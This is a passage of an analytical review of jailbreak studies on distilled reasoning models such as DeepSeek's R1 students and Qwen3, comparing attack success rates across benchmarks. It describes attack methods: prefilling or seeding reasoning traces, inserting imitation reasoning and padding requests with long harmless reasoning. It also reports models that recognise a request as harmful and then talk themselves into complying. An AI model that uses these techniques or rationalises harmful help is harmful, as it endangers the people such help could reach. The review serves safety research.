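The teacher's rate was 3.1%, so students that copied it perfectly should have become safer. The increases for Gemma and Qwen persisted when the researchers repeated the training, but Llama's four runs averaged 12.4%, practically the same as before. Some of Qwen's increase also reflects greater fluency. Incoherent responses did not count as successes, and after training Qwen gave fewer of them and more unsafe responses in Swahili and Javanese, which the training data did not include.

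Zhang and colleagues propose that three causes combined to produce the damage. Many of the teacher's responses discussed a dangerous subject at length while staying just within safe limits, and the students may have learned to discuss such subjects without learning the limits. The students may also have amplified the teacher's weaknesses. They may also have forgotten earlier training, which would fit the 5 to 8 point drop in all three models' GSM8K accuracy.

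To test the first idea, the researchers had a language model sort the teacher's responses. It classed 57.2% as simple refusals, 33.1% as borderline discussions and 9.7% as neither. Training on the simple refusals alone gave much better results, as the last column shows. But this also removed the "neither" group, which could include answers in which the teacher had complied with a harmful request. The improvement could therefore come from removing borderline discussions, removing harmful answers, or both. Students trained only on simple refusals might also refuse harmless requests more often, and the study's measures of success would not detect this.

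Gemma's result is hard to explain by flaws in the teacher. Its attack success rate more than doubled, from 5.0% to 12.0%, even when it was trained only on simple refusals. Unless the sorting missed many bad responses, the training data contained few flaws for the student to amplify, so forgetting is the likelier cause. A test of amplification would check whether students fail on the same kinds of request as the teacher, but Zhang and colleagues compare only overall rates and rates by language.

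The study also differs from reasoning distillation. Its students learned from o1-mini's answers without any traces, so the results provide little evidence about what a student picks up from a teacher's reasoning. DeepSeek's students learned mainly from mathematics and code, where R1 had few occasions to give harmful help that they could copy.

### Which causes would make seeded traces more effective

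Each of these causes would make a student model less safe in general. Whether the student is especially vulnerable to seeded traces depends on how much its behaviour changes when someone else has written the beginning of its reasoning.

Peng and colleagues' results show that further reinforcement learning fixed most of the general weakness in two of DeepSeek's distilled models but left them sensitive to a bad beginning. Before this training, starting from part of an unsafe trace multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by about 2. Afterwards, it multiplied them by about 8 for the 8B model and 24 for the 14B model. The figure of 24 is very rough because the baseline unsafe rate was only 1%.

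If distillation amplifies the teacher's flaws, we should expect only that the student is weaker in general. The student should make the mistakes it copied with or without a seed, so this explanation gives no reason to expect a seed to have an unusually large effect.

Erosion mostly predicts general weakness as well, with one exception. If training spreads the habit of confirming a first answer, a student should also tend to confirm an answer that an attacker has started. Yan and colleagues found some support for this when they began the trace with a sentence that committed the model to one of the effort-minimising habits. Harmful responses increased by about 10% on average across the eight models. But because they supplied the habit themselves, the experiment doesn't show that mathematics training had made the models more sensitive to inserted text.

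If distillation mainly changed how responses begin, the starting model's surviving behaviour could explain a special weakness in the student. An attacker who supplied the beginning would bypass the part that had changed, and the student would continue much as its starting model would. Qi and colleagues found this pattern in the safety training of chat models. Pathmanathan and Huang averaged over whole responses or looked only at the last token, so their results don't show whether it also holds for distilled students.

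The most direct prediction from missing training is that a student that has only imitated good traces should do badly when given a harmful beginning, because it has not practised recovering from one. The same reasoning applies to large models trained by reinforcement learning, unless their developers deliberately include bad beginnings in training. Attacks using prefilled reasoning also worked well on DeepSeek V3.2 in the Huawei study, so this kind of weakness is not limited to small students.

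## Whether students are more vulnerable than their teachers

Researchers often call distilled reasoning models less safe without saying what they are comparing them with. A student can be compared with its teacher, its starting model or a model trained by reinforcement learning, and the evidence supports a different conclusion for each. Most of this evidence comes from studies published in 2026, but they tested students from 2025, so the results describe early distilled models.

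### DeepSeek's students and R1

Struppek and colleagues tested R1 and seven of DeepSeek's student models. The table shows the share of requests for which a jailbreak succeeded in 115 attempts, first by repeating the plain request and then by prefilling the reasoning trace with all 23 strategies. Both judges had to agree that an attempt succeeded, and harmful instructions in the trace counted as a success.

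| Model | ClearHarm, plain | ClearHarm, prefilled | StrongREJECT, plain | StrongREJECT, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 74.9% | 95.0% | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76.0% | 96.1% | 75.7% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3% | 97.8% | 73.5% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 76.5% | 95.5% | 71.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.1% | 96.1% | 71.6% | 93.9% |
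| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 63.1% | 96.1% | 64.9% | 92.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 95.0% | 5.4% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (671B) | 83.2% | 99.4% | 21.7% | 90.1% |

Prefilling attacks worked about equally well on all eight models. On ClearHarm, they succeeded on between 170 and 178 of the 179 requests, depending on the model. Success rates for the six students from January 2025 differed by less than 3 percentage points, although the largest has over 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. But making many attempts per request can hide large differences between models. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance of success, at least one of 115 would succeed 99% of the time, so a model that complies on 4% of attempts would look almost the same as one that complies on 40%.

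Without prefilling, the ranking depends on the set of requests. R1 had the highest rate on ClearHarm, which focuses on weapons of mass destruction, but a far lower rate than the six January students on StrongREJECT.

The judges' separate verdicts help explain this. Qwen3Guard only classifies whether a response is harmful, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard also rates how much it would help, and the researchers counted only strong, actionable guidance. On plain ClearHarm requests, each January student gave at least one response that Qwen3Guard classified as harmful for over 99% of requests, compared with 94% for R1. By GPT-OSS-Safeguard's ratings, the students gave strong, actionable guidance for 64% to 77% of requests, compared with 88% for R1. So R1 was slightly less likely to give a harmful response, but its harmful responses were more useful, as expected of a much larger model. A student can therefore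 look safer than its teacher because it is less capable.

The January students also had a different teacher, a partly trained version of the original R1, whereas R1-0528 is an update that DeepSeek released in May 2025. Only DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B learned from the version in the table. Without prefilling, it was much safer than its teacher. It also did better against the single most effective prefilling strategy, a comparison less limited by success rates near 100%. That strategy succeeded on 53.1% of ClearHarm requests for the student and 96.1% for its teacher, and on 38.7% and 66.8% of StrongREJECT requests, respectively.

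A student can be safer overall and still be more sensitive to inserted text. One measure of this sensitivity is how much the best prefilling strategy multiplies the odds of success relative to five plain attempts. On ClearHarm, the best strategy multiplied the odds by about 21 for R1 and 12 for the student, but on StrongREJECT it multiplied them by about 10 for R1 and 24 for the student. The only matched pair from DeepSeek therefore shows no consistent difference in sensitivity.

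This pair is harder to compare because Struppek and colleagues ran R1 in a compressed form that stores each parameter in 4 bits, and the student in the usual 16-bit form. Compression can change a model's behaviour, and the study doesn't include an uncompressed R1 for comparison. The student also started from a much newer base model than the January students did.

R1 sets a low safety standard for its students. In DeepSeek's own tests without an outside filter, R1 was unsafe more often than GPT-4o. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a subsidiary of Cisco, in which attacks on R1 succeeded for all 50 HarmBench requests, so no student could do worse on that test. Comparisons between R1 and its students should leave out any filter that a company adds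 to the hosted teacher.

### Qwen3's students and their teacher

Struppek and colleagues also tested the six smaller Qwen3 models and Qwen3-32B, which is one of the two possible teachers of those six. In the table, "plain" again means at least one success in 115 attempts, and "best strategy" means at least one success in five attempts with the most effective kind of prefill.

| Model | ClearHarm, plain | ClearHarm, best strategy | StrongREJECT, plain | StrongREJECT, best strategy |
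|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (teacher) | 65.9% | 81.6% | 39.3% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 23.5% | 53.1% | 5.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.2% | 55.3% | 20.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.9% | 68.7% | 24.3% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.8% | 74.3% | 18.8% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 80.4% | 55.9% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.9% | 81.6% | 70.3% | 74.4% |

The four largest students were less vulnerable than Qwen3-32B in every column. The two smallest were sometimes more vulnerable. Qwen3Guard, which ignores how useful a response is, also found the students less vulnerable, so the teacher's greater ability doesn't explain this result. On plain ClearHarm requests, it found at least one harmful response for 92% of requests to Qwen3-32B and 50% to 77% of those to the four largest students.

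Li and colleagues found the same order using different requests and one response per request. On SorryBench without imitation reasoning, 21.9% of Qwen3-32B's responses were unsafe in the trace or the answer, compared with 15.6% for Qwen3-8B and 15.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The gap was smaller when only the answer counted: the rates were 13.3%, 11.5% and 9.3%, respectively.

These results suggest that a distilled model isn't necessarily more vulnerable than its teacher. The evidence is limited because the prefilling study doesn't include the other possible teacher, the original Qwen3-235B-A22B. Alibaba also distilled its students differently from DeepSeek, so the Qwen3 results can't show whether DeepSeek's simpler method passes on less of a teacher's safety.

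### Comparing students with their starting models

DeepSeek's 70B student offers the easiest test of whether distillation makes a model less safe, because it is the only student released in January that started from a safety-trained model. Comparing the other students with related chat models can show that a developer would have had a safer model by choosing the chat version, but not that distillation removed refusals.

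Zhang and colleagues, at the telecommunications company China Unicom, compared all six January students with chat models on CHiSafetyBench, a set of safety questions in Chinese. One part uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model can identify risky content, and a second part contains risky questions that the model should decline. The table gives the chat model's result first and the student's second.

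| Student | Multiple-choice accuracy | Refusals of risky questions | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
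| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

Zhang and colleagues describe an overall decline in safety because accuracy fell in four of the six pairs. But the share of harmful responses also fell in four pairs, and in the other two, the chat model used for comparison had given no harmful responses. The 70B student, the only one compared with the same model before distillation, became worse at identifying risky content but refused more often and gave half as many harmful responses.

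The accuracy results were worst on questions about discrimination, where all six students scored below the chat models and the 7B student lost 25 percentage points. Students also tended to respond less responsibly, even when they weren't harmful. A measure of responsible guidance fell by 13 points for both the 7B and 14B students but rose for the two Llama students. The researchers suggest that the 8B Llama student gained from Chinese text in DeepSeek's training examples, so part of its improvement may reflect better Chinese.

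CHiSafetyBench asks its questions without jailbreaks, so it may miss damage that appears only under attack. The results of Struppek and colleagues for the same 70B student and its starting model are mixed:

| Test | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| ClearHarm, plain, 115 attempts | 78.2% | 63.1% |
| ClearHarm, best strategy | 90.5% | 91.6% |
| StrongREJECT, plain, 115 attempts | 34.2% | 64.9% |
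| StrongREJECT, best strategy | 75.7% | 80.8% |

The student did not refuse plain ClearHarm requests more reliably than Llama, its starting model, although it seems safer on them. Qwen3Guard flagged at least one harmful response from each model for every request. The apparent difference in safety comes from GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which more often rated Llama's responses as detailed enough to count. On StrongREJECT, the student gave substantial help for nearly twice as many requests as Llama.

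Most of the deterioration on StrongREJECT depends on the student's reasoning trace. When the researchers closed the trace immediately so that the student answered without reasoning, 36.4% of the plain requests succeeded, close to Llama's 34.2%. Distillation had evidently not erased the starting model's refusals. The student refused less reliably when it reasoned first, although harmful text in the trace accounts for some of the difference.

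Li and colleagues report a much larger deterioration. With imitation reasoning at the end of the prompt, the attack success rate on AdvBench was 7.9% for the chat model and 58.6% for the 70B student. Their chat model was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but DeepSeek built the student from the 3.3 version. This difference probably matters little, because the two versions had similar rates in the plain tests by Struppek and colleagues (81.0% and 78.2% on ClearHarm, 42.5% and 34.2% on StrongREJECT).

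Scoring may matter more, because an attack counted as successful if the trace alone was harmful, and the chat model writes no separate trace. Li and colleagues don't break down the 58.6%, so it is unclear how often the student's answer was harmful. Text that imitates reasoning may also affect a reasoning model more than a chat model. Even so, the rise of 51 points on identical prompts is the strongest evidence that distillation can weaken a safety-trained model against this type of attack.

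Li and colleagues conclude that distillation systematically degrades safety, but their own results are less uniform. They found that it made two of the five students more resistant to imitation reasoning in the prompt. One was the 32B student. The other was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which they compared with Qwen3-8B on SorryBench:

| | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text in prompt, trace or answer unsafe | 16.1% | 9.0% |
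| Text in prompt, answer unsafe | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Text in output, trace or answer unsafe | 36.5% | 37.3% |
| Text in output, answer unsafe | 17.8% | 22.5% |

DeepSeek's student was safer than Qwen3-8B when the text was in the prompt. When the text was in the output, the two models were about equal overall, but the student gave more unsafe answers. Moving the text from the prompt to the output multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by 3.6 for the student and by 1.5 for Qwen3-8B.

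The prefilling results support the same conclusion. On ClearHarm, the best strategy multiplied the odds of success by 12 for the student and 10 for Qwen3-8B, relative to five plain attempts. On StrongREJECT, the factors were 24 for the student and 11 for Qwen3-8B. This is modest evidence that DeepSeek's student is unusually sensitive to text inserted into its own output, even though it is safer than Qwen3-8B without such text.

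It isn't evidence of damage, however, because Qwen3-8B was not the student's starting model. DeepSeek says the student started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not been trained as an assistant. Qwen3-8B is itself a distilled model that Alibaba built from the same base, so the table compares two ways of distilling. One possible explanation for the difference is that Alibaba's students were trained to continue from their own mistakes, but the two developers also used different teachers and data.

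Two of DeepSeek's students were safer than the base models they were trained from. Struppek and colleagues succeeded with 97.2% of plain ClearHarm requests on Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 14.5% on its student. The rate fell less for Llama-3.1-8B, from 87.2% on the base model to 74.3% on its student. On StrongREJECT, the rates fell from 84.7% to 5.4% for Qwen and from 85.3% to 73.5% for Llama. DeepSeek's training examples may therefore have taught these students some refusal, with the May examples used for Qwen teaching far more than the January examples used for Llama. Base models aren't trained to follow a chat format, so their scores are a rough baseline.

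*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) reports a steep fall in safety that illustrates how much the choice of baseline model matters. The study compared distilled models with chat models on HADES, a set of adversarial requests about subjects such as violence, fraud and self-harm. The chat models scored 80% for safety, and the distilled models scored 20%. The researchers judged only final answers, so harmful reasoning traces can't explain the gap.

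None of the chat models described as matched baselines was the starting model of the student it was paired with. DeepSeek's 1.5B and 7B students, for example, started from specialised mathematics models, while the baselines were general assistants. The 60-point gap shows that these students refused far less than available chat models of similar size, but not that they refused before distillation and stopped afterwards.

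The gap also depends on the test. In five plain attempts at each StrongREJECT request, Struppek and colleagues succeeded about equally often against both models in one of the same pairs, with 47.0% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 48.6% for the 8B Llama student. On ClearHarm, the chat model did worse, with attacks succeeding on 67.0% of requests, compared with 38.0% for the student.

### Distilled models and models trained by reinforcement learning

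Kini and colleagues also set out to compare three ways of turning a chat model into a reasoning model, which they call supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. They compared refusals of harmful requests only between distilled and chat models, so their comparison of the three methods covers only other behaviour. The table gives averages for each group of models under neutral instructions.

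| Group | Toxicity of continued text | Stereotyped responses | Refusals of harmless ethics questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models | 17.7% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41.9% | 4.5% | 82.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 31.4% | 14.4% | 15.8% |
| Distillation | 20.3% | 10.5% | 32.0% |

Distillation seems to do fairly little harm here. On average, the distilled models were about as toxic as the chat models, and they leaked less private information. When examples in the prompt encouraged disclosure, they leaked it 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the chat models. Despite the similar average toxicity, the 1.5B Qwen and 8B Llama students were more toxic than their paired chat models, while the 7B and 14B Qwen students were less toxic.

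A bigger problem is that the three groups overlap. The models in the supervised group, called s1.1, also learned from R1's reasoning traces, so they are distilled too. They differ from DeepSeek's students mainly because they were trained on about 1,000 examples instead of 800,000 and started from chat models. The reinforcement learning group includes Qwen3-4B, one of Alibaba's distilled students, and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, whose developers applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's 1.5B student.

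DeepScaleR is more informative than the group averages because the study also includes the model it was trained from, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B student. Under neutral instructions, DeepScaleR's toxicity was 23.6%, compared with 23.3% for the student and 11.9% for the chat model. Under instructions that forbade toxic text, the figures were 18.5%, 18.0% and 10.5%. The student already showed nearly all of DeepScaleR's increase over the chat model, and further training with reinforcement learning on mathematics barely changed its toxicity, although Kini and colleagues attribute the increase to reinforcement learning.

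The researchers propose that the size of the change in a model's behaviour explains the loss of safety. They measured it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the reasoning model P and the chat model Q over whole responses. With z for the trace and y for the answer, the divergence splits into two parts:

D(P(z, y) ‖ Q(z, y)) = D(P(z) ‖ Q(z)) + E[D(P(y | z) ‖ Q(y | z))]

The first part measures how differently the two models would write the trace. The second measures how differently they would answer after the same trace, averaged over traces from P. The total can be large even if the answers barely differ, because small differences add up over a long trace.

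The divergence is a poor measure of how much safety a model has lost. On the neutral toxicity prompts, it was 357 for DeepSeek's 1.5B student, 346 for DeepScaleR and 474 for the s1.1 model of the same size. Unlike Pathmanathan and Huang, Kini and colleagues did not average over tokens, so some of these values may mainly reflect long responses. DeepSeek's student also didn't start out as the chat model used as Q, so its divergence doesn't measure a change during training.

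Attacks on the reasoning trace provide a more direct contrast. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled traces with all their general strategies, the attacks succeeded on 25.7% of ClearHarm requests for GPT-OSS-20B and at least 95% for each of DeepSeek's students. Size can't explain the difference, since GPT-OSS-20B falls between the 14B and 32B students. Li and colleagues also rank GPT-OSS-20B as the safest of their 32 models, using the results from the most successful placement of imitation reasoning for each set of requests. They rank DeepSeek's students among the three most vulnerable families.

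The gap is real, but its size depends on the scoring. Attacks on GPT-OSS-20B succeeded for 58.1% of ClearHarm requests when scored by GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone, and for 96.6% when scored by Qwen3Guard alone. The combined figure is only 25.7% because both judges had to classify the same response as a success. Requiring agreement made little difference for DeepSeek's students, whose success rates were 96% to 98% under GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone. Under that judge, GPT-OSS-20B was still much more resistant than the students, but by less than the combined score suggests.

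The contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because GPT-OSS was also trained in safety deliberation. R1 went through extensive reinforcement learning, yet prefilled traces succeeded on 99.4% of ClearHarm requests against R1-0528. The other two families at the bottom of the ranking by Li and colleagues, Mistral-v0.3 and Seed-OSS, aren't R1 students either. The Mistral model is an older chat model that doesn't write a reasoning trace. In these studies, how much a developer invested in safety and whether the safety training covered reasoning predict resistance better than whether the model is distilled.

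## When further reasoning restores or undoes a refusal

A reasoning model can write thousands of words after an attacker's text ends, or after it first judges a request. As it writes, it can shift from complying towards refusing, or from recognising the danger towards helping.

### Reasoning after a forced opening

In the Huawei study, Li and colleagues tested ten models that can answer with or without reasoning first. When they forced the output to begin with harmful text, reasoning usually reduced harmful responses. GPT-OSS-120B gave harmful responses to 35.2% of AdvBench requests without reasoning and to none with it. Across the study, reasoning lowered the average attack success rate by 5.8 percentage points under the most insistent version of the forced text, even though a reasoning trace gives a model a second place to write something harmful.

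Struppek and colleagues found a similar contrast with GPT-OSS-120B. Their attacks succeeded 25% of the time when they seeded its trace and at least 99% of the time when they bypassed its reasoning. After a seeded trace, the model usually explained briefly why it couldn't help and then refused, but occasionally it ended its reasoning early and gave a harmful answer.

In both comparisons, the position of the foreign text changed along with the opportunity to reconsider. The text was in the trace when the model reasoned and in the answer when it didn't. A test by Struppek and colleagues on Qwen3-Next Thinking avoids this problem. The same forged reasoning succeeded on 54.8% of requests when the model could continue its trace and on 83.8% when it couldn't.

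Bypassing the reasoning also lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on MATH500 from 96.2% by 10 to 54 points, depending on the prefill. This loss of capability offers limited protection, because many harmful requests need factual knowledge more than long reasoning.

Without a forced opening, reasoning often made the models in the Huawei study less safe. The table shows unsafe responses on SorryBench without any imitation reasoning.

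| Model | With reasoning, trace or answer unsafe | With reasoning, answer unsafe | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6% | 11.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.9% | 13.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.4% | 9.3% | 6.5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 12.3% | 9.1% | 14.9% |
| Average | 16.3% | 10.8% | 9.3% |

Li and colleagues report that reasoning multiplied the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-32B by 3.1, or by 1.9 if only the answer counts. On average, reasoning made answers only slightly less safe, and it made GLM-4.5-Air's answers safer. The GPT-OSS models and Seed-OSS also resisted jailbreak prompts better when they reasoned, so the effect depends on how a model has learned to use its reasoning trace.

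### Harm that stays in the trace

When R1 and Qwen3 models write harmful instructions in the trace and then refuse, studies that read only the answer disagree with studies that read both. If r is the share of unsafe traces that end in a safe answer, the two measures are related by

P(trace or answer unsafe) = P(answer unsafe) + r × P(trace unsafe)

The gap between the measures therefore grows with the number of harmful traces and with how often the model recovers from them.

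Li and colleagues report all three rates for nine reasoning models on SorryBench, which is enough to calculate r. The table shows the results for outputs that begin with the insistent text.

| Model | Training | Unsafe traces | Share of these ending in a safe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | 33.4% | 67% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Distilled by Alibaba | 27.6% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distilled by Alibaba | 28.3% | 66% |
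| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Distilled by DeepSeek | 29.7% | 50% |
| Nine-model average | | 26.0% | 61% |

For Qwen3-8B, 17.8% of responses had an unsafe answer and another 18.7% had an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer, so 36.5% had unsafe content in the trace or the answer. Some of the apparent recoveries may not be real, because the judge tended to flag traces that only discussed a danger.

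When the foreign text was in the model's own output, DeepSeek's student recovered from unsafe traces less often than Qwen3-8B, although the two wrote about the same number of them. Both recovered from about 43% of unsafe traces when the text was at the end of the prompt instead.

### How often models reason their way out of a refusal

In self-jailbreaking, the opposite of recovery, a model recognises a request as harmful and then reasons its way to complying, with no attacker text in the trace. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied this in nine reasoning models trained on harmless material such as mathematics and code. The models included DeepSeek's 7B and 8B students and three s1.1 models, which also learned from R1's traces. When asked how to steal customers' card details, for example, one model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences,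 although nothing in the request suggested this. Other traces treated the request as hypothetical or fictional, or speculated about legal exceptions.

Between 60% and 95% of the models' answers to plain StrongREJECT requests were harmful, compared with under 5% for Yong and Bach's baseline models. Self-jailbreaking accounted for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The behaviour did not seem to come directly from the training examples, since the researchers found none of the phrases common in s1.1's self-jailbreaking among the roughly 1,000 examples used to train it.

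The rates of harmful answers are high partly because the threshold was low. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least 2 out of 5, and a 2 was meant for mostly unhelpful responses with one useful detail. Yong and Bach also limited the reasoning to 500 tokens, which could have cut off some traces before the model returned to refusing.

They report that the models had recognised the harm in more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases. But their instructions for detecting self-jailbreaking already required the model to understand clearly that the request was harmful, which makes this figure less informative. In a separate test, the models labelled 95% to 99% of StrongREJECT requests as unsafe when asked. Every request in that set is harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

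Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, give better evidence that models recognise the harm, because they assessed recognition separately from the outcome. They divided each trace into risk awareness (the model notes a possible danger), risk analysis (it weighs that danger) and response strategy (it decides what to do). They then used 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts to check whether models that gave unsafe responses had missed the danger or had noted it and helped anyway.

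Nearly 80% of the unsafe responses they analysed followed a recognised risk. For R1, the figure was 93.7%. The researchers classified how the models had overridden their own judgement:

| Model | Reinterpreted the request as benign | Treated a warning as sufficient | Faulty logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.9% | 57.0% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 39.2% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.9% | 57.9% | 5.2% |
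| Qwen3-32B | 36.9% | 59.0% | 4.2% |

R1 and its 70B student look almost the same here, but the Qwen3 models are also close to them, so the similarity is weak evidence that the student inherited the pattern from R1.

The two studies report very different rates of self-jailbreaking largely because they define it differently. Mao and colleagues count cases where the model helps but adds a warning, whereas Yong and Bach look for a sentence that rationalises helping. Without the warning cases, the share for R1 would fall from 93.7% to about 40%, which is within Yong and Bach's range. The comparison is rough because the WildJailbreak prompts already contain jailbreaks, while the StrongREJECT requests are plain. Still, many of these models seem to have learned to treat noting a danger as enough, even when the danger should stop them from answering.

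### What changes inside the model

Yong and Bach looked for the cause in the activations of s1.1-7B and its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Using contrasting instructions, they found one direction in the starting model's activations that tracked compliance and another that tracked how harmful a request seemed. They then measured how strongly each direction was present at the end of each sentence in a trace:

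score = (h · v) / ‖V‖

Here h is the activation in one layer, v is the direction in that layer, and ‖V‖ is the combined length of the direction's vectors across all layers.

At the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, the compliance score was strongly positive in s1.1-7B and strongly negative in the model it was trained from. Training on harmless reasoning had therefore already made the model more inclined to comply, and the rationalisations it writes when self-jailbreaking seem to add to that tendency.

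To isolate the effect of the rationalisation, the researchers stopped the trace at a self-jailbreaking sentence and had the model rewrite that sentence until it no longer rationalised helping, leaving everything before it unchanged. Across 102 cases, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. The replacements lowered compliance by 0.2 and raised harmfulness by 0.1.

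This is good evidence that the self-jailbreaking sentences shift the model's internal state. It doesn't show how often the model would have refused without them, because the researchers compared the scores and not the final answers. When they strengthened the harmfulness direction after a self-jailbreaking sentence, the model refused more often. That shows the model could still refuse at that point, but the same intervention might also produce refusals in models that comply for other reasons.

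A rationalisation doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. Yong and Bach trained a version of s1.1-7B with some added examples of safety reasoning, and about 37% of its safe responses still contained self-jailbreaking. The model had become less inclined to comply, so it could rationalise helping and still refuse.

These results are hard to reconcile with the refusal signal that Yin and colleagues measured. That signal dropped only just before the answer in poorly aligned models, and at that point it dropped little or even rose in better-aligned ones. If self-jailbreaking explained most failures, the signal should have fallen earlier, at the rationalising sentences. Their probe may have responded to the dangerous subject rather than to refusal, or models may fail in both ways, with some traces arguing for compliance and others reaching no clear verdict.

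### Long harmless reasoning

A refusal can also weaken when the trace contains no argument against it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that models became easier to jailbreak when they reasoned at length about harmless material before turning to a harmful request. On 100 HarmBench requests, the attack success rate was 94% for o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 100% for Grok 3 Mini, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and Seed 1.6 Thinking. The study did not test any of DeepSeek's distilled student models.

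The researchers call the proposed mechanism refusal dilution. To study it in Qwen3-14B, one of Alibaba's distilled models, they found a direction in the model's activations associated with refusal. Removing this direction raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%. The direction therefore affects the model's behavior, which they couldn't have established with a probe alone.

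They then added harmless reasoning to the context, ranging from about 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. As this reasoning grew longer, the refusal signal weakened for harmful requests, especially in the later layers, but hardly changed for harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much attention the model paid to the harmful part of the prompt, H, relative to the harmless part, P:

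ratio = Σ_{t in H} αₜ / Σ_{t in P} αₜ

where αₜ is the attention weight on token t. The ratio fell as the trace grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. "Dilution" suggests that the extra text simply crowds out the request, but crowding alone would shrink the top and bottom of this fraction in the same proportion and leave the ratio unchanged. The fall means that the model's remaining attention to the prompt also shifted towards the harmless part.

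Disabling six of the attention heads with the clearest decline weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random heads, so these heads evidently support refusal. It is less certain that long reasoning causes jailbreaks through them, because the experiment disabled the heads directly and measured the refusal signal, not the model's answers.

The behavioural evidence that reasoning length affects the attack's success is weaker than the high success rates suggest. Zhao and colleagues automatically refined their prompts using each target model's earlier responses, so the rates reflect that refinement as well as the length of the reasoning. When they tested GPT-5-mini on 50 requests, the attack succeeded 72% of the time at minimal reasoning effort, 76% at low and 68% at high, a difference of at most four requests.

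An initial test on s1-32B, a distilled model related to s1.1, did show a steep rise in compliance. The model complied with 27% of harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally and 80% when they prompted it to reason for longer. But the model was reasoning about the harmful request itself, so the rise could come from self-jailbreaking or from the added instruction to work through the request in detail, rather than from dilution.

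Extra reasoning therefore seems to help when the model uses it to decide whether to answer and has learned to act on its conclusion, as GPT-OSS-120B usually did after a seeded trace. It is more likely to hurt when the model reasons about how to be useful despite the danger, or when most of the trace is about something else. Increasing a model's reasoning budget without changing how the model uses it is not a reliable safety measure.

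### Whether distilled students recover less often

If practice with their own mistakes helps models recover, models trained by reinforcement learning should recover better than students that have only imitated good traces. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) adds that small departures from the teacher's style accumulate over a long trace until the student reaches situations that never occurred in its training.

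The largest test of this prediction is in mathematics and code. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, took problems that a model could solve and inserted part of the model's own reasoning about a different problem into its trace. They did this with 15 models and measured how often the models still reached the right answer. The table shows some of the results on problems that every model normally solved.

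| Model | Training | Recovery, mathematics | Recovery, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distilled by Alibaba | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 79.7% | 47.9% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Distilled from QwQ-32B | 85.6% | 74.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled from R1 | 69.8% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distilled from R1 | 60.6% | 40.6% |
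| DeepScaleR-1.5B | The 1.5B student, then reinforcement learning | 82.4% | 65.1% |
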